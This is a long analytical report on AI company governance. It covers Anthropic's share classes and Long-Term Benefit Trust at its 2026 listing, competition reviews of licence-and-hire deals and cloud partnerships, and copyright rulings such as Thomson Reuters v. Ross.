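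The trustees' main power comes from a special class of shares, which at first let them elect one of five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic kept this commitment, and when it listed, the Trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats. But Anthropic also created a new share for the listing, which gives its founders a majority of nearly all the other votes.

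### Five classes of shares

The table follows Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last version of the prospectus before the sale.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the election of the other directors | No |
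| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Anthropic's Class A shares together can never have more than 49.9% of the general votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. A public benefit fund that Anthropic set up holds 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of the company, so there are about 17 billion shares in total. The founders own about a tenth of the company and have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2%. They would still control 50.1% of the general votes, and issuing more Class A shares would not dilute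 that.

The seven founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share. If three support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, the share's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders in effect decide. The share disappears if the company that holds it goes 90 days with fewer than three of the founders in it.

Giving founders extra votes is common. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with this structure beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Those returns offer shareholders some reassurance, but they don't show whether founders with so much power make safe products.

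Anthropic's structure did not put investors off. Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83, including extra shares the underwriting banks had an option to buy. Those extra shares raised the offering from $81.3 billion at the debut to about $93.5 billion. The sale is strong evidence against OpenAI's 2024 argument for a conventional structure, at least as a general rule, because Anthropic's structure is even less conventional than OpenAI's and its investors got almost no say.

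### Electing the directors

The Trust elects four directors, and the founders elect three through their Class F shares. Public shareholders can vote on those three seats but cannot change the result as long as most of the founders agree.

Earlier investors also lost some influence. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous author loops, describes the board shortly before the listing. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. After the listing, the founders' votes decide all three seats.

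The Trust's majority of four seats out of seven is not fully secure. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on one by TechCrunch, explains that one of the four seats belongs to a "designated" director. When the Trust nominates this director, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of the employees.

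If the trustees wanted a board that would dismiss the chief executive, they could fill three seats with people who agreed. If the three directors elected by the founders were opposed, the designated director would have the deciding vote, and the employees could end up choosing that director. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

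In 2023, OpenAI employees defeated the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic gives its employees a formal vote, which might settle a similar dispute before it led to a walkout. But employees who own shares have a financial reason to oppose a costly delay, so they may be a poor safeguard when safety and profit conflict.

A founder also sits on the committee that can challenge the Trust. Nasdaq requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Such a company also doesn't need a majority of independent directors or an independent pay committee, though it still needs an independent audit committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. Anthropic's lead independent director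 is Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

The Trust had not been using its full majority. One of the directors it had elected resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in late October, leaving three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by others. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties, so for at least five months the other three directors could have defeated the Trust's three by voting together. The trustees may have been searching carefully for a replacement, and there is no evidence that the vacancy changed any decision.

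### Ending the Trust

Morley and colleagues listed three ways of changing the Trust's powers in 2023:

1. The trustees and the stockholders could agree to a change.
2. The trustees and the directors could agree to one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
3. A supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

They described the third as a "failsafe" for stockholders. The required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful, but they did not say how large it was.

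An older version of the company's charter suggests how high such a threshold might be. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a clause that could be satisfied by 85% of the general votes, not counting the Trust's shares, or by a combination that included 75% of the votes of most preferred stock. But its author doubts that this clause is the failsafe, which may be in the Trust's own agreement. The charter in force in September 2026 supports that doubt because, according to loops, it lets stockholders convert the Trust's share into an ordinary one only if the Trust consents.

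The Trust's agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026. Later that month, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the Trust operated under undisclosed terms. loops wanted Anthropic to publish the Trust agreement and a voting agreement, which might require the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Investors could hardly judge the Trust's independence without these agreements.

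Who could end the Trust depends on whether the founders' new share, Class F, counts in the vote. Suppose ending the Trust takes 85% of the general votes. If Class F counts, the founders start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. Investors could not end the Trust without the founders, because investors have at most 49.9%. If Class F does not count, investors could end it without the founders, although the founders' own Class A shares would give them most of the 15% needed to block it.

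If Class F does count, investors would gain power when Class F disappeared. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The Trust would then control the board, but a large majority of investors could end the Trust without any founder's consent.

According to the Reuters report, the company's directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit if the Trust's share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission. The directors would then be the only people responsible for the mission, and they would depend on the new holder for their seats.

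### Selling the company

Under Delaware's default rule, a merger needs approval from the board and then from stockholders with a majority of the votes. If Anthropic keeps that rule, the founders can approve or block a merger by themselves in the stockholder vote. But the Trust's four directors can stop a merger at the board vote if the designated director votes with the other three.

Those four directors do not take orders from the trustees. If one of them favoured a sale that the trustees opposed, the trustees would have to replace that director before the sale went through. Anthropic must therefore warn the trustees before it takes certain major steps. According to loops, these include transferring most of the company's shares and transferring a sufficiently capable AI model. Notice of a model transfer matters because a company could give away its most dangerous technology without selling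 itself.

Harvard Law School professor Jesse Fried says some board decisions also need a supermajority. If a sale is one of them, the three directors the founders elect could probably block it too. A buyer could not avoid the board by purchasing Class A shares on the stock market, because even all of them would carry 49.9% of the general votes and no say over the Trust's four seats.

Anthropic's directors also have more freedom to reject a high takeover offer than those of an ordinary company. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Gadinis argues that Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a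 public benefit corporation such as Anthropic can weigh the harm a buyer might do against the money.

After the founders' share disappears, the board will split into three groups, each serving a three-year term. A buyer could then replace only about a third of the board each year, even if the Trust no longer existed. Many American companies once used this arrangement to defend against hostile takeovers, but most large ones have dropped it because it also protects directors from dissatisfied shareholders.

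### Who can sue over the mission

Shareholders who together own at least $2 million of Anthropic's stock can sue its directors over the balancing duty. That threshold depends on ownership rather than votes, so partners such as Amazon and Google, which hold Class N shares, could probably sue too. Every founder owns far more than the minimum.

The Trust almost certainly could not bring such a case, because it owns only one share, which carries no right to profits and is neither 2% of the company nor worth $2 million. It has to replace the directors instead.

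The Trust itself is harder for the public to hold to its purpose. The 2023 agreement gave the right to enforce it to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who had owned enough of the company for long enough. If the trustees ignored a serious danger because acting on it would hurt profits, those with the clearest right to sue them would be the company and investors who had benefited from their inaction. Because the Trust is not a charity, no attorney general supervises it, whereas the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise OpenAI's Foundation.

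Even a shareholder willing to sue would struggle to win, partly because public benefit is much harder to measure than profit. Anthropic's founding reasoning also gives directors a defence. A director accused of releasing a risky model too soon could argue that a delay would let less careful rivals take the lead, which would be worse for humanity. The director might be sincere and even correct, but the same argument can justify almost any decision that makes money.

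Anthropic's mission has some legal force, unlike the motto "Don't be evil" in Google's 2004 prospectus. But there is little experience of enforcing a benefit purpose in a company this large. The listed public benefit corporations before Anthropic included the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva, all far smaller.

### Whether investors should be able to remove a guardian

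Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, compared Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, which they say are the only for-profit companies ever to have had guardians able to override investors. They think such guardians can damage both the investors and the mission, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), which draws on their paper and an interview with Fried.

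When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors, who would choose their own successors, could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold nearly $1 billion of pension fund holdings in Unilever. Unilever's market value fell by at least $20 billion over the following months.

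In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors, giving the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its whole ice cream business.

The financial damage is hard to measure. Unilever's shares fell more than a fifth in the six months after the announcement, but those months included its unpopular bid for GSK's consumer health business. The mission's failure is much clearer, because the directors could not make Unilever respect their decision.

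Fried sees the same pattern in OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, after which Altman returned and most of the directors who had voted against him left. He argues that their attempt to make OpenAI safer probably made it less safe, though he does not say they were wrong about Altman.

Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors can end the Trust and remove the directors it elected. Fried thinks this "kill switch" makes trustees more careful, so they can push the company in a safer direction but will back off if most investors strongly object. He also notes that the Trust elects only some of the directors, while OpenAI's Foundation appoints them all. Even so, he expects Anthropic's structure to slow some decisions, and says nobody has tested it under pressure.

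*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* draws the opposite conclusion from the same power. If stockholders can overrule or abolish the Trust, its control of the board may mean very little. Investors would leave the trustees alone until safety became expensive, then remove them when the public needed them most.

Both arguments depend on the size of the supermajority and on who owns the shares. If ending the Trust takes 85% of the votes, investors with 16% can block it, so a few large shareholders who care about safety might be enough. If it takes two-thirds, blocking it would require more than a third of the votes, which would be much harder to find after a decision that cost shareholders a lot of money. The critics are right that a trust shareholders can remove cannot guarantee safety. Fried's cases suggest that making it permanent would not guarantee safety either, because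 owners and employees can defeat it by other means.

But Fried spoke in June 2026, before the plan for the founders' share became public in September. If that share counts towards the supermajority, the founders decide whether investors can use the kill switch. The trustees would then have less reason to fear shareholders and more reason to avoid offending the founders, two of whom run the company. Fried's argument for investor discipline does not justify that arrangement, because the Trust exists partly to check the company's leaders.

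Defenders can reply that the founders are a check on investors. The founders accepted a board on which others can appoint the majority, and they have promised to give away most of their wealth. The prospectus describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true of these seven people, but accountability then depends on their character, because none of them needs to win an election to keep their part in Class F.

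### Companies without a guardian

Most AI companies have nothing like the Trust. Musk's xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and gave up that status in 2024, the same year he sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. xAI has since merged with SpaceX, whose shareholders have no public benefit duty to enforce. SpaceX also requires a 3% stake to sue on its behalf over directors' other duties, which excludes all but the largest shareholders.

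Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left senior positions at OpenAI, and each founded an AI company without a guardian. Fried and Reiter treat this as a sign that even people worried about safety do not want one. It could also mean that founders who already control a company see no need for a guardian, or that these two had watched one fail at OpenAI and expected investors to remember it.

Choosing to be an ordinary company does not evade accountability, since injured people have the same legal claims. An ordinary company also makes no promise of public benefit that might lead customers or officials to trust it more. But it has nobody inside with both the power to put safety ahead of profit and no money at stake. Whether that makes it more dangerous depends on whether such people ever use their power, and there is not yet a public example of this at Anthropic.

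### Legal powers and actual decisions

The clearest gap in the documents is over who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had not seen any explicit instruction in Anthropic's prospectus that the board should have the final say. OpenAI, by contrast, has a written agreement that lets a safety committee stop a release.

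The Trust cannot fill that gap directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the prospectus, trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they objected to a model's release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them. Replacing directors could take weeks, especially if employees had to vote on the change, while the company might release the model in a day.

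Much therefore depends on whom the trustees choose. The chair, Neil Shah, leads a global health organisation. The other three in late October were Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". All four have experience of high-stakes decisions, but none is known mainly for technical AI safety work, so they may rely on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a model is dangerous.

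Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who heads the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. Narasimhan's work at Novartis means he knows how to judge whether a product is safe enough to sell. The committee's existence does not show how often it has asked for a delay or whether management agreed.

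Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the trustees. The founders helped select the first trustees, which could make them loyal to the mission or to the founders. The documents are consistent with either, and the difference would show only if the two loyalties conflicted. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly. She thinks competition from Chinese models with fewer restrictions could tempt American companies to relax their own.

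Outsiders would learn more from records of past decisions than from another description of Anthropic's structure. Anthropic could publish how often trustees asked for information and did not get it, whether they have ever opposed a nominee, and which releases directors have delayed at a cost to the company. Ellen Aprill, an emerita law professor at Loyola Law School, says outsiders have trouble judging how well AI companies govern themselves because the companies have to disclose so little. A stock market listing will add financial disclosure, but a company can meet most of those rules without revealing how its board argued about safety.

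Share classes also don't show how much influence suppliers have. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the chip company Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it money toward that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its stock at the listing. Google invested about $10 billion, and in exchange the further financing Anthropic could request from it fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. Neither company can elect a director, but Microsoft also had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023, and its offer to hire OpenAI's staff still helped reverse the board's decision to fire Sam Altman.

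## Merger inquiries: investments and hires that stop short of takeovers

Google and Amazon own large stakes in Anthropic but cannot elect any of its directors. Competition authorities are among the few officials who can demand the documents that show how much influence such investors have. Their main tool is merger review, which lets them block a deal that would leave customers with too little choice. Since 2024, large technology companies have repeatedly obtained an AI start-up's staff and technology without buying the start-up, and officials have had to decide whether these deals count as mergers.

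### What triggers a review

Two competing companies have a reason to keep prices down and improve their products, and that reason weakens if one buys the other. Authorities prefer to examine a merger before it happens, because separating two companies is hard once they have combined their staff and technology.

In the United States, the Clayton Act bans a company from acquiring another's shares or assets if this may substantially lessen competition. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to report large acquisitions to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before completing them. Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with "acqui-hiring" in the tech sector* (2026) puts the threshold for most deals at $133.9 million. A company that acquires neither shares nor assets does not have to report the deal, whatever the price.

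British law covers more deals. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that brings two "enterprises", meaning business activities rather than legal entities, under common ownership or control. The lowest level of control is "material influence". According to Willkie's *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026), a buyer generally has this if it owns 25% of a company, and sometimes with less if it also has a board seat. The target must also have enough British turnover, or the deal must give the two businesses a combined share of at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA normally has four months after a completed deal becomes public to refer it for an in-depth investigation.

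The European Commission can prohibit a merger only if it would significantly impede effective competition, as Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU's Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* explains. The Commission's thresholds depend on turnover, and a start-up with few paying customers may not reach them. *A new approach to competition policy* says national regulators may have to deal with smaller acquisitions, using powers to call in a deal or general antitrust rules. Torys reports that the Commission is encouraging member states to refer such deals to it.

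Suppose a technology company wants a start-up worth $1 billion. If it buys the shares, it must report the purchase to the American authorities and wait before completing it. It could instead pay $900 million for a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's software, which the start-up could still license to others, and offer jobs to the founders and engineers. The start-up still exists and owns its software, so the company can argue that it acquired neither shares nor assets. American officials call these deals "acqui-hires" or "reverse acqui-hires".

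### Microsoft and Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in 2022. It made Pi, a free chatbot that it promoted for its emotional intelligence. In March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several of their colleagues. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision published with the sums removed, describes how the deal worked:

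1. Inflection and its shareholders accepted a payment to give up any legal claims against Microsoft over the hiring. The rest of the deal depended on this waiver.
2. Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees, and the vast majority accepted. Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI.
3. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property.
4. Microsoft enlarged an existing line of credit to Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could use it.
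5. Some of the employees who had moved gave Inflection technical support for a transitional period.

The American senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) put the payment at about $650 million in a letter to the FTC and the Justice Department. Inflection kept Pi and ownership of its technology, appointed a new chief executive and turned to business customers. Five months after the deal, it said it would limit free use of Pi.

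Microsoft told the CMA that there had been no merger. It said each employee had resigned and accepted an individual offer, which did not depend on how many colleagues accepted theirs. Microsoft said it had bought the licence so that its new staff could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. It said it had not wanted Pi, Pi's users or the brand, because it already had a chatbot, Copilot.

The CMA disagreed, relying on a distinction the UK Supreme Court has drawn between a business and "bare assets". A buyer has acquired a business if it gets more than it could have got by hiring people and buying equipment separately on the open market. Microsoft got a team that already had shared projects and ways of working and that carried on developing consumer AI, whereas a hundred engineers from a hundred companies would need time to learn to work together. Because AI products soon become outdated,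 the CMA thought that a team with the right know-how could be enough for a merger even without a licence.

Inflection's British turnover was too low for the deal to qualify for review, so the CMA measured Microsoft and Inflection's combined share of UK web visits to chatbots in February 2024. It was 60% to 70%, of which Inflection contributed at most five percentage points. The CMA counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's because it took the view, for this decision, that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. ChatGPT probably accounted for most of the total, so the deal qualified largely because of Microsoft's earlier investment in OpenAI, even though Inflection's chatbot had very few British users.

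The CMA may soon have less freedom to choose such a measure. Bristows' *UK-centric deals remain a priority for the UK Competition & Markets Authority* describes a government proposal to limit the CMA to value, cost, price, quantity, capacity and number of workers. Pi was free, so its sales would have shown little, and lawyers could argue about whether web visits are a "quantity". The government also wants to define material influence more tightly, but Mondaq's *Refining the UK competition regime* concludes that the CMA would still have had grounds for its inquiries into AI partnerships.

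In September 2024 the CMA cleared the deal. Pi had struggled to keep its users, and competitors did not see its emotional intelligence as a threat because they could easily copy it. None of the potential business customers found Inflection's models more attractive than those of more established suppliers.

At this first stage, the CMA needs only a "realistic prospect" of a substantial loss of competition to send a deal for deeper investigation. The clearance is therefore fairly strong evidence that losing Inflection as a competitor did little harm. It is not evidence on other questions, such as whether Inflection's investors and remaining staff got a fair deal or whether Pi's users were safe. The finding on jurisdiction matters more for venture legalism. The CMA was able to use a 2002 statute to examine what had actually happened, even though Microsoft had divided the deal into separate contracts.

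### Larger deals since 2024

The table follows the senators' letter, apart from the price of the Character.AI deal, which comes from press reports.

| Deal | Reported sum | What the large company got | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | The co-founders and a licence | The Justice Department opened an investigation |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | More than $14 billion | A 49% stake and the chief executive | Scale AI cut 200 employees and ended work with 500 contractors |
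| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Two founders, the research team and a non-exclusive licence | Cognition AI bought the rest of Windsurf the same month |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $20 billion | The founder, the president, other staff and a non-exclusive licence | The senators asked for close scrutiny |

Meta bought 49% of the shares in Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. Google, Scale AI's largest customer, then left, as did many others, because they now regarded the company as effectively part of a competitor. Their departure suggests that people in the industry thought the stake gave Meta real influence.

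Licence-and-hire deals continued in 2026. In June, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulators, that such deals had existed in Silicon Valley since at least the 2000s but had usually involved a handful of engineers. He said the billion-dollar versions made him "a little nervous".

### The American response

American officials worry that companies choose this structure to avoid reporting a deal, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). They also worry that a large company can cripple a young competitor by hiring away its staff, even without buying it.

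The FTC's top antitrust official said in March 2026 that the deals appear designed solely to avoid the duty to report (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). If the FTC could prove that, it could use an existing regulation that tells officials to disregard any arrangement made to avoid reporting and to apply the law to the substance of the deal. But a company may have another reason for the structure. Microsoft's explanation that it had no use for a second chatbot is at least plausible.

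Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026) reports that Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, said in January 2026 that the agency can examine unreported talent deals. But without a report, the agency loses time. Ferguson told MLex that the agency had become better at learning of such deals early, and that completed ones are hard to undo.

New rules were still at an early stage in the first half of 2026. In *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), the FTC and the Justice Department said that some deals had left a start-up "intact but not competitively viable", and asked whether the reporting rules should cover such deals. They also said that investors who buy securities that later convert into voting shares need not report the purchase until they convert them, when a competitor may already be gone.

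A more detailed merger reporting form took effect in February 2025, but a federal court in Texas struck it down a year later. The FTC appealed, but had to go back to accepting the previous form, which was nearly fifty years old and which it considered inadequate.

The FTC opened an investigation into the Inflection deal in 2024 and an informal inquiry into a similar deal between Amazon and the start-up Adept. Neither had led to a public challenge by February 2026, when the senators wrote their letter. This proves little, because American agencies can close an investigation without giving reasons. The FTC may have found no harm, or found harm but doubted it could win in court.

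Competition agencies may also lack staff or independence. Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant* links greater caution at the FTC and the Justice Department to the loss of experienced staff. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* says that a Supreme Court decision left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is. Paul, Weiss's *UK Government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes* reports that the CMA's interventions in Britain fell sharply in the year before the government's 2026 proposals. Such a decline can reflect a change in policy as easily as a change in the deals.

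### Cloud companies as investors

A large company can also gain influence by investing in a start-up that then becomes its customer. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about three such partnerships. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The staff report, the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), draws on documents submitted up to September 2024 and on public information up to January 2025. It gives these publicly reported figures:

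| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

FTC staff use the term "circular spending" for deals in which a cloud company invests in a developer that agrees to spend the money on the company's computing. Suppose the company invests $4 billion, the developer spends $4 billion on its computing, and providing that computing costs $2.5 billion. The company gets its $4 billion back as revenue, so its shares in the developer have a net cost of $2.5 billion. One investor noted in an internal document that its risk was small because it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if the developer failed. Another listed the cloud commitment first among its reasons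 for the partnership.

Besides shares, the partnerships variously gave the investors part of the revenue, a right to be consulted, or advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and for more than three years one person sat on both companies' boards.

Some terms restricted developers. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when the FTC gathered its documents. At least one partnership in effect stopped the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before offering it on the investor's cloud. Some investors could see a developer's confidential finances, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, which left the developer dependent for computing power on a company that was learning how to compete with it.

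Developers benefited too, through discounted computing power, engineering help and access to the cloud companies' business customers. Microsoft also built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI. The report identifies three risks: other developers might find it harder to get computing power and skilled staff, partners might find it harder to change suppliers, and investors might misuse sensitive information.

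The FTC staff's report on three AI partnerships is good evidence of what the contracts allowed but weak evidence of their effect on competition. The staff collected no evidence from competitors, and they had to withhold so many details that readers often cannot tell which company a finding concerns. People on both sides overstated what the report showed. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC at the time, said in the agency's press release that the report showed how partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* replied that the agency had investigated and "found nothing", although the staff had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law.

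The CMA looked at the same three partnerships as possible mergers. It opened its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, after Sam Altman's dismissal and return. According to Macfarlanes' *Open and shut*, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. By then, more than four years later, it was too late to review the original investment, so the CMA had to ask whether Microsoft's control had increased since. In 2025 it decided that Microsoft's control had not increased enough and closed the case.

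### The case for these deals

Licence-and-hire deals began as a way to salvage something from failing start-ups, and the Inflection deal partly fits that description. The CMA found that Inflection would have had significant difficulty winning customers from competitors. The deal allowed its engineers to continue their work with Microsoft's money and its remaining managers to try a different business. If the authorities had blocked the deal, Inflection might have closed anyway.

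Employees also have a strong interest in being free to leave. A rule that treated every group of departing engineers as a merger would let regulators, or a former employer, delay people's moves to new jobs. Microsoft made this argument to the CMA, calling hiring an important part of a free and competitive labour market.

Ferguson doubts that most buyers want to destroy a competitor. He told MLex that developers of language models compete so intensely that a company is more likely to want a start-up's technology for its own products. But according to Torys, Meador worries that some firms hire skilled people mainly to keep them away from competitors.

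The rescue argument is weaker for the later deals, because companies seldom pay so much for a failing business. Meta's deal valued Scale AI at about $29 billion, and Nvidia paid $20 billion for a licence and some of Groq's staff. A fairer test would compare start-ups that made such deals with similar ones that sold outright or stayed independent, and follow their products, prices and employees for several years.

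### Who loses a route to accountability

When companies report a merger, officials can ask competitors and customers about it while it is still possible to stop it. If a deal goes unreported, competitors and customers lose the chance to object beforehand. They can still complain or sue afterwards, but a judge is unlikely to order a team of engineers to return to their old jobs.

The start-up's remaining employees may lose more, though merger review would not necessarily have helped them. Authorities protect competition, and even an ordinary takeover can end in redundancies. But when a buyer purchases all of a start-up's shares, an engineer with common shares sells them too. In a licence-and-hire deal, the money goes to the company or to the people who leave. An engineer who stays may own shares in a business without a team unless the board pays out some of the money.

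Small shareholders face a similar problem. A merger normally needs a shareholder vote, and in Delaware investors who think the price is too low can often ask a court to value their shares. A licence usually needs only the board's approval. The founders who negotiate it may also be negotiating their own jobs with the same company, which is a conflict of interest. Shareholders can still sue the directors over the deal unless they have agreed not to. Inflection's shareholders were paid to give up their claims against Microsoft over the hiring.

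A buyer that merges with a start-up takes on its liabilities, but in a licence-and-hire deal they stay with the start-up, which may have little money left to compensate people injured by its product. Suppose a start-up receives $1 billion for a licence, pays $950 million of it to shareholders and has no other assets. If injured users later win $200 million, they can collect only $50 million. The deal has made the start-up what Shavell calls judgment-proof.

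Creditors can sometimes recover money that a company paid to shareholders when it could not cover its debts, although this is harder if nobody had sued before the payment. Injured users can also argue that the large company shares responsibility for the product, as families did when they sued Google along with Character.AI.

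## Court records: copyright claims and claims for harm

Writers whose books ended up in AI companies' files and parents who blame a chatbot for a child's death have gone to court. Veitch's example of venture legalism is AI companies copying creative work to train their models, which they regard as lawful. In 2025 Veitch said that "no legal finding has yet contradicted this and imposed sanctions".

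By December 2026, judges in the United States and Germany had ruled against AI companies over copying, and Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit. How far these outcomes undercut Veitch's remark depends on the kind of record each case left. A complaint contains untested allegations. A ruling decides a legal question, sometimes only provisionally. A settlement ends the case by agreement, usually without any admission by the defendant.

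### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

American law allows copying without permission if the use is "fair". Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A "transformative" use, which gives the material a new purpose or character, is more likely to be fair.

Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded the start-up Ross Intelligence. Its software answered plain-language legal questions with passages from court opinions, which have no copyright. A contractor called LegalEase wrote about 25,000 memos to train the software, each containing a question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". LegalEase based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service.

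On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Ross Intelligence's use of Westlaw headnotes to train its AI was not fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were original enough for copyright, and Ross had used them to build a direct competitor. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Ross argued that its customers never saw the headnotes, but the court regarded training as an intermediate step and called the use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

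This is the legal finding that Veitch said was missing. It also counts against his strong thesis, since the judges applied old copyright rules to machine learning without much difficulty. Using LegalEase as a contractor did not shield Ross, which did not dispute on appeal that LegalEase's copying counted as its own.

The case is less impressive as a sanction. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, declined to decide fair use in 2023. He changed his mind in *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025), where he acknowledged that he had done so late. By then Ross was bankrupt, according to a post on Matthew Sag's website, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), so Thomson Reuters may collect very little.

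The case was also unusual because the copier was a tiny company and the copyright owner a large one, which had used the same headnotes to train its own AI search tool. Anyone who thinks old rules protect established firms from newcomers could cite this ruling as an example.

Lawyers disagree about how much *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* matters for chatbots. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), whose title states its conclusion, was written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) lists differences from the cases against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: Ross's software generated no new text, Thomson Reuters's headnotes were not very creative, and the two companies' products competed directly.

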